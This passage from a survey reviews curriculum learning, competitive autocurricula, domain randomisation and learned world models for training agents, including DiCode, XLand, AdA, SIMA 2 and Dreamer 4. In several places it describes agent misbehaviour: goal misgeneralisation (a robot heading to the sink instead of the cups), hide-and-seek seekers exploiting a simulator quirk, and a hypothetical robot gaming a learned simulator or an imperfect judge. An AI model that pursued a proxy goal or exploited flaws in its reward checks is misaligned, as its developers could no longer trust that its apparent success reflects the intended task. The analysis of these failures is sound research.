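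In plain mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this teacher performed about as well as the replay methods. In mazes with the key and door, it beat them all. Prioritised level replay did extremely poorly with the older regret estimates but was the best of the other methods with the new one. Sampling for learnability also did poorly, perhaps because a success rate doesn't reflect how the student succeeded or failed. When the researchers enlarged the training mazes to 17 and then 21 squares per side, all the methods they tested got worse, but the new teacher's lead grew.

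Training with the new teacher takes about four times as long. It also requires a program that identifies which settings determine what the student will see next. Identifying them is easy in a grid but much harder with a robot's camera.

### Levels written as code

All of these teachers adjust settings that a developer has defined. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) instead had a language model write levels as programs, which can change starting equipment, terrain and some of the game's rules, such as how much damage an enemy does. Some of these levels are therefore new environments in Zhang and colleagues' strict sense.

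The researchers trained students for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight their way down through underground floors. Their system, DiCode, runs the following loop:

1. The program picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time.
2. The language model receives a description of that level and the student's success rates, including those in the full game. It describes a new level and then writes the code.
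3. The program discards code that fails to run.
4. The student trains on new levels, stored levels and the full game, which always gets 20% of the training.

An early level gave the student workstations and extra equipment so that it could practise making iron armour. Once the student did well, the language model wrote a variant without this help. Students also received a large bonus for achieving a level's goal. Without it, they would have collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored what the level was meant to teach.

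After two billion steps, DiCode's students scored an average of 48.55 on 1,024 held-out worlds. The best alternative, which used a new random world for each episode and no curriculum, scored 41.59. Prioritised level replay and sampling for learnability did no better than random worlds, but they could choose only the terrain. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated gnome warriors, which live on that floor, in 15% of episodes, while no other method's students defeated any.

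Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. When the language model could set goals but not change the levels, the score fell to 42.82. When it got no information about the student or the parent level, the score was 41.12, slightly below training with no curriculum. Choosing the parent level at random lowered the average only to 46.44, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. Smaller language models also produced worse curricula.

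This is some of the best evidence that a curriculum can teach skills that ordinary training misses. But it isn't clear evidence that the environment matters more than pretraining. Although DiCode's student learned from its own experience, its teacher had learned from human text which steps lead towards a difficult goal.

DiCode also uses learnability to choose levels, so it can favor levels from which the student can learn nothing. If a coin toss decides the outcome of a level, the success rate stays at 0.5 and learnability stays at its maximum. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) train a teacher on a signal of this kind, rewarding it for the student's total improvement across a fixed set of evaluation levels, minus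 a penalty if the improvement is uneven.

### Navigation or planning

Most of these tests require navigation more than planning. In a plain maze, where mistakes can be undone, a student can succeed by exploring systematically and remembering where it has been. JaxNav mainly tests whether a robot can steer around obstacles towards a goal whose direction it knows.

The locked door adds a dependency between steps, but a student could handle it with a rule such as "pick up any key you see". Some of the hand-designed problems from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do require long-term planning. Craftax has the longest chains of dependent steps, and making armour before going underground helps only much later. But the recipes are the same in every world, so a student can learn their order as a routine.

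These studies measure success but do not look for plans inside the student's network or edit them, as the Sokoban researchers did. The results show that a good teacher can expand what a student can do, but not that the student does it by planning. Researchers could test this by training the same DRC on Sokoban with several teachers and comparing the plans they find inside it. A teacher that maximises regret should favour levels where pushing the nearest box to the nearest target prevents a solution, and planning should help most on those levels.

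### Learning the wrong goal

A student can also show *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, because training rarely or never separated that goal from the right one. A robot trained to fetch cups that always stood beside the sink may have learned to go to the sink rather than to the cups. If so, it will still navigate skilfully to the sink after someone moves the cups to a shelf. Better planning makes this failure worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

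In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a regret-maximising teacher can prevent goal misgeneralisation. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. A student that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average, so at most 0.01 if α is 1%. In practice, training falls short of the best possible average score by some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce the wrong-goal student, because its average score is within ε of the best possible.

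A teacher that maximises regret would concentrate on the rare levels, where this student may miss nearly all of the possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a student comes within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the levels. The proof assumes that the student can see the whole level, and the guarantee is weaker if it sees only part.

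The researchers tested this in three maze games with a mouse as the student. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the mouse on levels that separate the two goals.

| Game | Most training levels | Test levels | Wrong goal | Share of separating levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
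| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, even useless ones | About 10% |

Regret-based teachers usually needed fewer levels that separated the goals. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of prioritised level replay and ACCEL that the researchers tried worked when these made up 1% of the levels. The most successful teacher combined ACCEL with exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each level. It worked in all three games even when only 0.001% of the levels separated the goals.

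Regret can be computed exactly only when a program can solve the level. When ACCEL had to estimate the best achievable score from the student's own results, it did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. The separating levels have so few chests that a student rarely gets a high score there by chance. The estimated regret therefore stays low, and the teacher seldom chooses the levels the student most needs.

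If no training level separates the goals, a teacher that only replays levels cannot help. ACCEL could prevent the failure if its edits could create such a level, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward must also be correct in that level. A developer who never considered that the cups might be outside the sink may have rewarded reaching the sink, and changing the choice of levels will not correct that.

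## Large task spaces and competing agents

Opponents can also create a curriculum for each other without an algorithm choosing the levels. Whenever one player improves, the game gets harder for the other. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls a sequence of challenges that arises this way an *autocurriculum*.

Leibo and colleagues present competition as a way around the "problem problem", their name for the slow work of designing enough new environments to keep agents learning. Their example is a one-player version of Go, in which the player puts black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones makes it a game that has occupied people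 for thousands of years.

An opponent can also push an agent out of a local minimum. An agent with a successful habit has little reason to try anything else until an opponent learns to beat that habit. The agent's reward then drops, and ordinary training moves it towards new behaviour. If this happens often enough, competition could provide some of the intermediate steps to general skills that Ngo thought most environments lack.

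But in games like rock-paper-scissors, competing agents may cycle through the same few strategies forever. They may also forget how to beat an old strategy, which then becomes useful again. Developers usually counter this by training agents against many varied earlier opponents as well as the latest one.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) tested competition in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

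A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, each hider earns 1 point per step if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' scores are the reverse. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps even though there is no reward for touching them.

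| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Dragging a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
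| Locking all the boxes too | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents can ride a box only because of a quirk in the simulation, which lets them push themselves along while standing on the box and holding it.

The later strategies took a lot of training. The standard model needed 132 million games over 34 hours on OpenAI's distributed system to start locking the ramps. Runs that used a quarter or an eighth as much experience per update never converged.

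Which strategies appeared also depended on the environment. With random walls, all six appeared even when each team had one player and the boxes never varied in number or shape. Without walls, only the first four appeared with teams of varying size, and only the first two with one player per team. Baker and colleagues held the batch size constant, so the comparison is close to an experiment that changes only the environment. Every version included competition, so competition alone was not enough to produce the later strategies. Variety may not be the whole explanation either, because the walls were also useful for building forts.

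The researchers then trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with untrained ones and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each wall.

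The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had played hundreds of millions of games involving forts learned this slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, though they reached the same score. Agents taken from the first stage, before any use of tools, also did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Competition had taught the agents to build forts without giving them a general ability to build. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

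### Whether the ramps and boxes required planning

Locking a ramp looks like foresight because the hiders do it while the seekers are still frozen and the ramp poses no threat yet. Riding a box takes several dependent steps, since the seeker has to bring the box to the ramp before it can climb on. The arenas also vary, so a fixed sequence of movements would not work.

But the hiders learned about the danger by losing millions of games to it. The objects always worked the same way and the goal never changed, so the hiders could have learned to value locking a ramp without predicting that a seeker would climb it. They also moved from one strategy to the next over the course of training, and no hider had to foresee a new attack during a game.

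Baker and colleagues did not look for plans inside the network or try to edit them, as researchers later did with Sokoban agents. They added extra ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually, but a third ramp requires the same response as the first two. A better test would introduce an unfamiliar object that seekers could climb, let the hiders observe how it works, and check whether they secure it before any seeker uses it against them. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that competition can teach long sequences of useful actions, but only weak evidence that it teaches planning.

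### XLand

Hide-and-seek has one goal, but a world model is more useful to an agent that has many. DeepMind's XLand varies the goals along with the terrain and the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) divides each task into a world, a game and a set of other players.

A program builds the world from tiles and ramps, then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player gets a goal made from simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near the yellow cube and do not see the opponent". Some goals can be met in more than one way. The researchers calculated that about 200 basic relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The other players include the best agents from earlier rounds of training.

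Most random tasks are too easy or too hard, so the program tests each one first. It runs the task ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It keeps the task only if the random player does badly and the agent usually beats that player but seldom scores highly. Several agents train in parallel with different thresholds for this test, and the program periodically replaces weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

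The agents trained in five generations, and each generation after the first began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations earned rewards for repeatedly achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to handle objects. Later generations trained on ordinary goals.

The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve. This is a low bar, since one successful moment in a two-minute game is enough. Its median score was 112% of the best that a mixture of reference agents could achieve, and its score at the tenth percentile of tasks was 82%. It also played versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not among its training games.

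### AdA and hidden rules

The 2021 agent got one attempt at each task and could not see its reward. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), to improve over repeated attempts. They used *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent practises on so many different tasks that it learns how to learn a new one. In training, AdA got up to six attempts, or trials, at each task. The world was reset after every trial, but AdA kept its memory. During testing, the network's parameters stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from what AdA remembered.

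XLand 2.0, the new version of the environment, also varies what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube. Some rules are partly or wholly hidden, so the player has to discover them. The training pool contained 25 billion combinations of worlds and games.

Given more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players, especially over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People also solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player must use one object to move another, a kind of tool use that is extremely rare in XLand.

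### Environment against scale

Bauer and colleagues changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Their experiments are unusually direct evidence in the dispute over environments and scale because they varied both in the same agent.

| What changed | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the gain was greater for the larger model |
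| Task selection | Random, a filter for suitable difficulty, or estimated regret | Both selection methods clearly beat random choice, and regret did best |
| Memory design | Plain recurrent network, one that can look back at stored moments, or transformer | The plain network failed to adapt, and looking back recovered most of the transformer's advantage |
| Memory length | 100 to 700 stored time steps per layer | Longer memory helped, especially over many trials |
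| Model size | 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters | Larger models did better, especially on their weaker tasks |
| Early guidance for the large model | With or without a smaller teacher | Without a teacher, the 265-million-parameter model did worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did better |

In the first result, a larger model gained more from the larger pool, probably because it overfits a small pool more easily. Bauer and colleagues also found that a simple environment can limit the benefit of a larger model. At least in XLand, the environment and the model seem to work together, so the first result is hard to credit to either alone. Neither helped much without a suitable memory.

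Task selection also mattered in the earlier system, where performance fell by about 65% when Stooke and colleagues trained agents on unselected tasks. Removing the parallel population lowered performance by about 20%, and replacing the network with a simpler design as well lowered it by roughly another 30%. The original network was structured to match XLand's goals, with separate estimates for each way of achieving a goal, so this comparison doesn't test a general-purpose architecture.

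The AdA experiments do not establish which ingredient matters most. Bauer and colleagues used different training settings for different comparisons and ran each version only once, although they report little variation between runs. The larger task pool had both more layouts and more games (sets of goals and rules), so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The largest model was not always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

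### Adapting by trial and error, or planning ahead

Suppose the coffee machine has four unlabelled buttons. A robot adapts by trial and error if it presses each one, notes which makes coffee, and goes straight to that button next time. It plans if it predicts that a tall cup will not fit under the spout and chooses a shorter one before starting.

The results clearly show that AdA adapts. In one held-out task, it tried different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end. Once it had found the right pair, it collected the objects more efficiently in later trials. AdA may have planned what to try, and even a perfect planner would have to experiment when the rules are hidden. But its scores would also rise if it had only learned to try things systematically and repeat what worked.

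AdA's training method includes a small learned model that predicts rewards, values and AdA's own choice of actions four steps ahead, so AdA is not strictly model-free. But four steps take about half a second and a trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, so the model looks much too short a time ahead to plan a whole task. Better evidence of planning would come from tasks with visible rules in which a wrong combination ruins the trial. If AdA chose the right sequence on its first attempt, trial and error within the task could not explain its success.

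There is some evidence that the 2021 agent did not plan. In one test, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both the black and yellow ones, but those two were not near each other. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute until it came upon an arrangement that worked. In another test, it threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, then froze the slab in place and used it as a ramp. It failed when a task required several ramps.

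The agent also failed when an object lay across a chasm, because it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place it could not escape, so training had never penalized it for moving without looking first. This fits the argument that irreversible mistakes make planning useful. AdA's training did include combinations that could ruin a trial, but the next trial restored the objects, so experimenting remained a good strategy.

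### Whether a vast number of tasks is still narrow

Bauer and colleagues put the number of possible tasks in XLand 2.0 at more than 10⁴⁰. The main objection is that this figure counts combinations of a few ingredients, and the tasks all share the same simple objects, controls and physics. The failures with the chasm and the improvised tool fit this objection, since both tasks required something that the generator rarely or never produced. Human demonstrations helped AdA with some tasks but could not make up for what was missing from its training.

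Broad training can make new skills quicker to learn even when it does not teach those skills directly. Stooke and colleagues trained their agent for another 30 minutes on each of several hand-designed tasks, and its reward rose by an average of 340%. Agents trained from scratch for the same amount of time received no reward on most of these tasks. In one task, the agent had to lead another player, who was following it, onto a particular floor. It failed completely at first but succeeded consistently after the extra training. XLand 2.0 also varies the rules for what objects do, so its tasks include many different environments in Zhang and colleagues' strict sense.

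These results show that the agents learned more than their training tasks. They give less support to the claim that the agents would be useful in a kitchen, because all of the tests took place inside XLand, with a familiar body and familiar kinds of objects. The transfer tests for the hide-and-seek agents also took place in their own simulated world, and those agents gained little from their earlier training.

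### What later systems kept

Some later researchers kept selecting tasks and opponents automatically. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that stores a separate set of high-regret levels for each opponent. It chooses the level and the opponent together because a level that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another. DiCode, the Craftax system, also uses automatic selection but is not limited to a fixed list of settings.

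Bauer and colleagues hoped that models like AdA, trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, might become the usual starting point for real-world control problems. Developers of vision-language-action models usually start instead from a model pretrained on human text and images.

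## Simulated physics and generated worlds

Unlike the hide-and-seek and XLand agents, a robot eventually has to work outside a simulator. Developers often train robots in simulators because practice on real machines is slow and wears them out. But no simulator copies the real machine exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on a simulated detail, such as the exact friction of a cup, that is wrong in the real world.

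Domain randomisation is the usual remedy. The simulator draws new values for friction, weight, lighting or delays in each episode, so the policy can't rely on any one value. Developers hope the real values fall within the ranges used. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on computer-generated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Without randomisation, its error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, which is no better than guessing. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

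### Ranges that widen by themselves

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube after training only in simulation. They gave the policy one small goal at a time, either turning the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The policy earned 5 points for each goal it reached and lost 20 if it dropped the cube.

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real world, and ranges that are too wide may make the task too hard to learn. The researchers therefore had a program widen them as the policy improved:

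1. Every setting starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In some episodes, the program fixes one setting at the lower or upper end of its current range and draws the others at random from theirs.
3. It records how many goals the policy achieves. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the end back in.
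5. In the remaining episodes, it draws every setting at random. The policy trains on both types of episode.

By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is about 9.8 on Earth), and the cube weighed between 36 and 158 grams. The researchers measured the overall breadth of the ranges as

H = (1/d) Σ log(upper end − lower end)

where d is the number of settings and the sum covers all of them. H was −0.08 for a policy trained for two weeks and 0.48 for the best policy, which trained for months. The best policy's ranges were therefore about 1.75 times as wide on average.

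To test whether the gradual widening mattered, Akkaya and colleagues used a simpler task, turning a plain block to a target position. They trained one policy with widening ranges and others with ranges fixed at four different widths, then tested them all on a separate set of simulated conditions. The policy with widening ranges learned much faster, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. This is good evidence that the order of training can save time, but it doesn't show that the other policies could never have caught up. The researchers suspect that with wide enough ranges, a policy trained without a curriculum would learn nothing.

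Automatic ranges also improved performance on the real hand. With equal training on the block task, a policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 goals in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, and one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3, so choosing by simulated scores alone would have meant picking the policy that did worse on the real hand.

### The solver planned and the hand carried out the plan

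The researchers then tested the Rubik's Cube policies on the real hand, with ten trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Source of information about the faces | Average goals achieved | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
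| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

For convenience, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 26 turns and 17 flips. The best policy completed it in only two of ten trials, but even a 20% success rate would require each of the 43 steps to succeed about 96% of the time if the steps were independent.

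A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the whole sequence of face turns, so none of these policies had to plan the solution. Akkaya and colleagues state that the difficulty lay in sensing and control, and the curriculum taught the hand to handle the cube robustly.

The policy learned something about its surroundings while it worked. Its parameters stayed fixed, but it had a memory, and in 10,000 simulated trials the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4. When the researchers erased the memory or changed the physics halfway through a trial, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. Although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size, a probe trained on the memory could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy. The probe could barely distinguish heavy cubes from light ones.

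The hand also usually recovered when it turned the wrong face, turning it back and then continuing with its original goal. This resembles AdA's adaptation over repeated trials more than planning. Knowing the cube's size helps with the next finger movement, and a policy could use that knowledge without comparing possible futures.

### Random machines in two dimensions

The hand practised one task under many conditions, whereas *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varied the tasks and the bodies. Its simulator builds flat scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. It controls all the motors and thrusters in the scene, so its body may be a car in one level and a snake in the next.

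A program generates the levels at random, and most are either trivial or impossible. The researchers used sampling for learnability to choose among them, trained each agent for five billion steps, and tested it on 74 held-out levels that people had designed. Without further training, the agent solved most of the small test levels, which have few parts, and fewer of the medium ones. Its progress on large levels was slow and uneven, perhaps because more of the random levels at that size were impossible.

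Sampling levels for learnability beat random sampling at every level size. On large levels, agents trained on randomly sampled levels did worse than an agent that acts at random. Prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which estimated regret from the agent's best past results, did not significantly beat random sampling. This agrees with what Rutherford and colleagues found in JaxNav, although the two studies share an author.

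In the Car-Ramp level, a car has to jump a gap to reach the goal. The agent earns a little reward for getting closer and loses reward for backing away, but the car has to back up for a run-up to be fast enough to make the jump. Agents trained on this level alone for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and after a little extra training it succeeded reliably.

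Ngo's second question concerns this type of trap. Training on the level itself led to a local minimum, whereas broad training gave the agent a starting point from which small improvements led to the solution. But Matthews and colleagues stress that this pattern was the exception, appearing in only two of the 74 levels. Extra training on a particular level usually worked better for the general agent than for a new one, though the general agent learned more slowly on a level with a thruster and large obstacles.

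Reversing to get a run-up could reflect foresight, or the agent may have learned from other levels that gaining speed often helps. A 5% success rate is at least as consistent with a habit that occasionally succeeds by luck as with a calculation. The researchers did not look for plans inside the network. They also did not intend the agent's skills to carry over to real robots, since the simulator has only two dimensions.

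### Practising inside a learned world

People wrote the rules of all these simulators. For a realistic kitchen, they would have to describe how milk spreads, how cloth folds and how a capsule jams. An alternative is to learn the simulator from recordings. A world model can serve as an environment if it receives the agent's action and predicts the next observation. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model learns to predict the next frame in recordings from the earlier frames and the action taken.
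2. The agent starts from a recorded scene and chooses an action.
3. The model predicts the next observation, and the agent chooses another action in response.
4. After a number of steps, the agent receives a reward for what happened in the predicted scenes.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, and the process repeats.

Training an agent in a learned world is different from planning with a world model. The trained agent can act without the model afterwards, so its success does not show that it plans when it acts. MuZero, by contrast, uses its model before every move, as do some robots.

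The Dreamer agents are the best-known examples. Researchers often test such agents on collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where every world is different. The player has to gather wood, then make a series of better tools, each from materials mined with the previous one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier Dreamer was the first program to get a diamond from scratch without human data. Every Dreamer agent that the researchers trained found one within 100 million steps, while the strongest alternatives got no further than tools such as the iron pickaxe. But these agents still had to play the real game to collect their training data.

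*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from recorded play and practised only inside its world model. When tested in the actual game, it became the first agent to obtain diamonds without having practised in the game. The model has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million compress the images and 1.6 billion predict what happens next. Dreamer 4 did much better than the offline version of VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned from human play, while using a hundredth of the data.

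Two comparisons help to explain the result. Dreamer 4 did better than agents that only copied the recorded actions, and was more reliable and efficient, so practice added something that imitation had not. Among agents that only imitated, those that started from what the world model had learned did better than those that started from Gemma 3, Google's open model pretrained on text and images, or from scratch. At least in Minecraft, learning to predict the game was better preparation for playing it than general pretraining.

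This does not clearly support either side of the dispute. Dreamer 4's environment is itself a network pretrained on recordings, so an agent trained in it can learn only what those recordings contain. The model's input is also limited to the last 192 frames, less than ten seconds at 20 frames per second. If the agent leaves a chest behind and returns a minute later, those frames contain no record of what was in the chest.

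Collecting a first diamond also shows only that the agent can complete the chain of steps, not that it usually does. As in Craftax, the agent may have learned the order of the recipes as a routine.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team started from a pretrained language model instead. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemini family. It watches a game as video, without access to the game's internal state, and produces keyboard and mouse commands, written reasoning and replies to the user.

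SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. Most of its gameplay data came from people. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so that each instruction came before the actions it led to. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. The researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's other abilities. Finally, SIMA 2 trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically.

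In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players, though it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. The team then tested both agents in two held-out games: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and 50 types of Minecraft task from MineDojo. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each. In MineDojo, it completed at least one task in 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 did so in two.

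These tasks are difficult for beginners. People who had never played the games succeeded at roughly 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these figures directly with SIMA 2's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

### What Gemini supplied and what the games taught

Gemini supplied most of SIMA 2's understanding of language and of the world. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or in emojis, although its gameplay training was in English. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it infers that it should look for a red one. SIMA 2 could also draw on the large amount of text about Minecraft, which probably explains much of its lead over SIMA 1 in MineDojo. ASKA is a better test of whether SIMA 2's skills carry over, because far less has been written about that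 game.

But Gemini could hardly play the games without training in them. In the ten training environments, the unmodified Flash-Lite model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. *SIMA 2* concludes that pretraining on text and images does not by itself produce competent action. That conclusion is fair, but the scores are not evidence that Gemini can't plan, because a model can correctly plan to chop down a tree and still fail to aim the mouse at it.

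SIMA 1, by contrast, had trained in many of the same games but lacked Gemini's knowledge, and in ASKA it could do little more than open the map or pick up an object beside it. The two comparisons suggest that SIMA 2 needed both pretraining and practice with the controls. They don't show how much the variety of games contributed, because SIMA 2 differed from SIMA 1 in both its base model and its training data. Training copies of the same Gemini model on one, three and ten games, with equal amounts of data, would measure that contribution.

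The game training also weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower in mathematics and almost 20% lower on a test of difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest.

For longer tasks, the team had Gemini Pro watch the game and give SIMA 2 instructions every so often. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram. The work is divided much as it was for the Rubik's Cube hand, except that a language model now decides on the steps. SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks and remembers only a short stretch of play.

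### Practice in Genie 3

Genie 3, another DeepMind system, generates a world from a text description or an image and lets a player move through it in real time. The SIMA Team used it to test whether SIMA 2 could improve by practising in generated worlds. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

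The team first tried this process in ASKA, on a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially reached the success threshold of 50 on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. These scores may be too high, because they came from the same model that had supplied the training signal. In a more convincing second test, the team let Gemini choose the practice tasks, then gave the improved agent instructions for working through the game's stages. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

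SIMA 2 practised in towns and cities generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The team then tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom, and it outscored the original agent on most of them.

If the scores are accurate, the skills clearly carried over from one type of scenery to another. But the tasks mostly involved finding and approaching things, which an agent can do without planning ahead, as it can in a plain maze. *SIMA 2* describes the result as preliminary.

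### Mistakes by the world and by the judge

A learned world becomes less reliable the longer an episode lasts, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If 1% of predictions contain a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a run of 100 predictions has a 37% chance of containing none. Physics engines written by people have a milder form of this problem. In the engine behind Kinetix, small errors would make resting objects slowly sink into each other, so Matthews and colleagues added a correction that pushes them apart. A rule spread over billions of parameters is much harder to correct. Developers can keep practice episodes short, but that also removes the late consequences that make planning worthwhile.

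Agents may also exploit the mistakes. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward in the simulator, even if it would not work anywhere else. The seekers that rode on boxes in hide-and-seek exploited a quirk in physics written by people. In a learned simulation of a kitchen, an empty cup might sometimes become full when the camera turns away and back. A robot trained there could learn to look away instead of pouring. Domain randomisation helps against tricks that depend on one particular friction or weight, but developers can't deliberately vary a mistake they don't know about.

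Generated worlds have no built-in score either, so another model usually has to judge success. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 90% of successful attempts but also accepts 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 82% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If it succeeds 5% of the time, only about 19% are, and training on the accepted attempts mostly teaches the agent to repeat failures that the judge accepts. An imperfect judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

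### Self-improvement without outside help

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests self-improvement in ten Game Boy games from five series. An agent may practise in the first game of each series, without demonstrations, instructions or rewards from the game. It then attempts 50 short tasks in each of the ten games. A program, rather than a model, checks whether it has succeeded by comparing frames from the screen.

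Without practice, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The researchers tried three methods of self-improvement on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

| Method | What the agent does | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | Attempts the tasks directly | 40.7% |
| Learned world model | Predicts the screen that each button would lead to and picks the best | About 39% |
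| Self-judged practice | Sets itself tasks and trains on the attempts it considers successful | 22.6% |
| Written guides | Explores in search of unfamiliar screens, then writes advice for itself | 41.5% |

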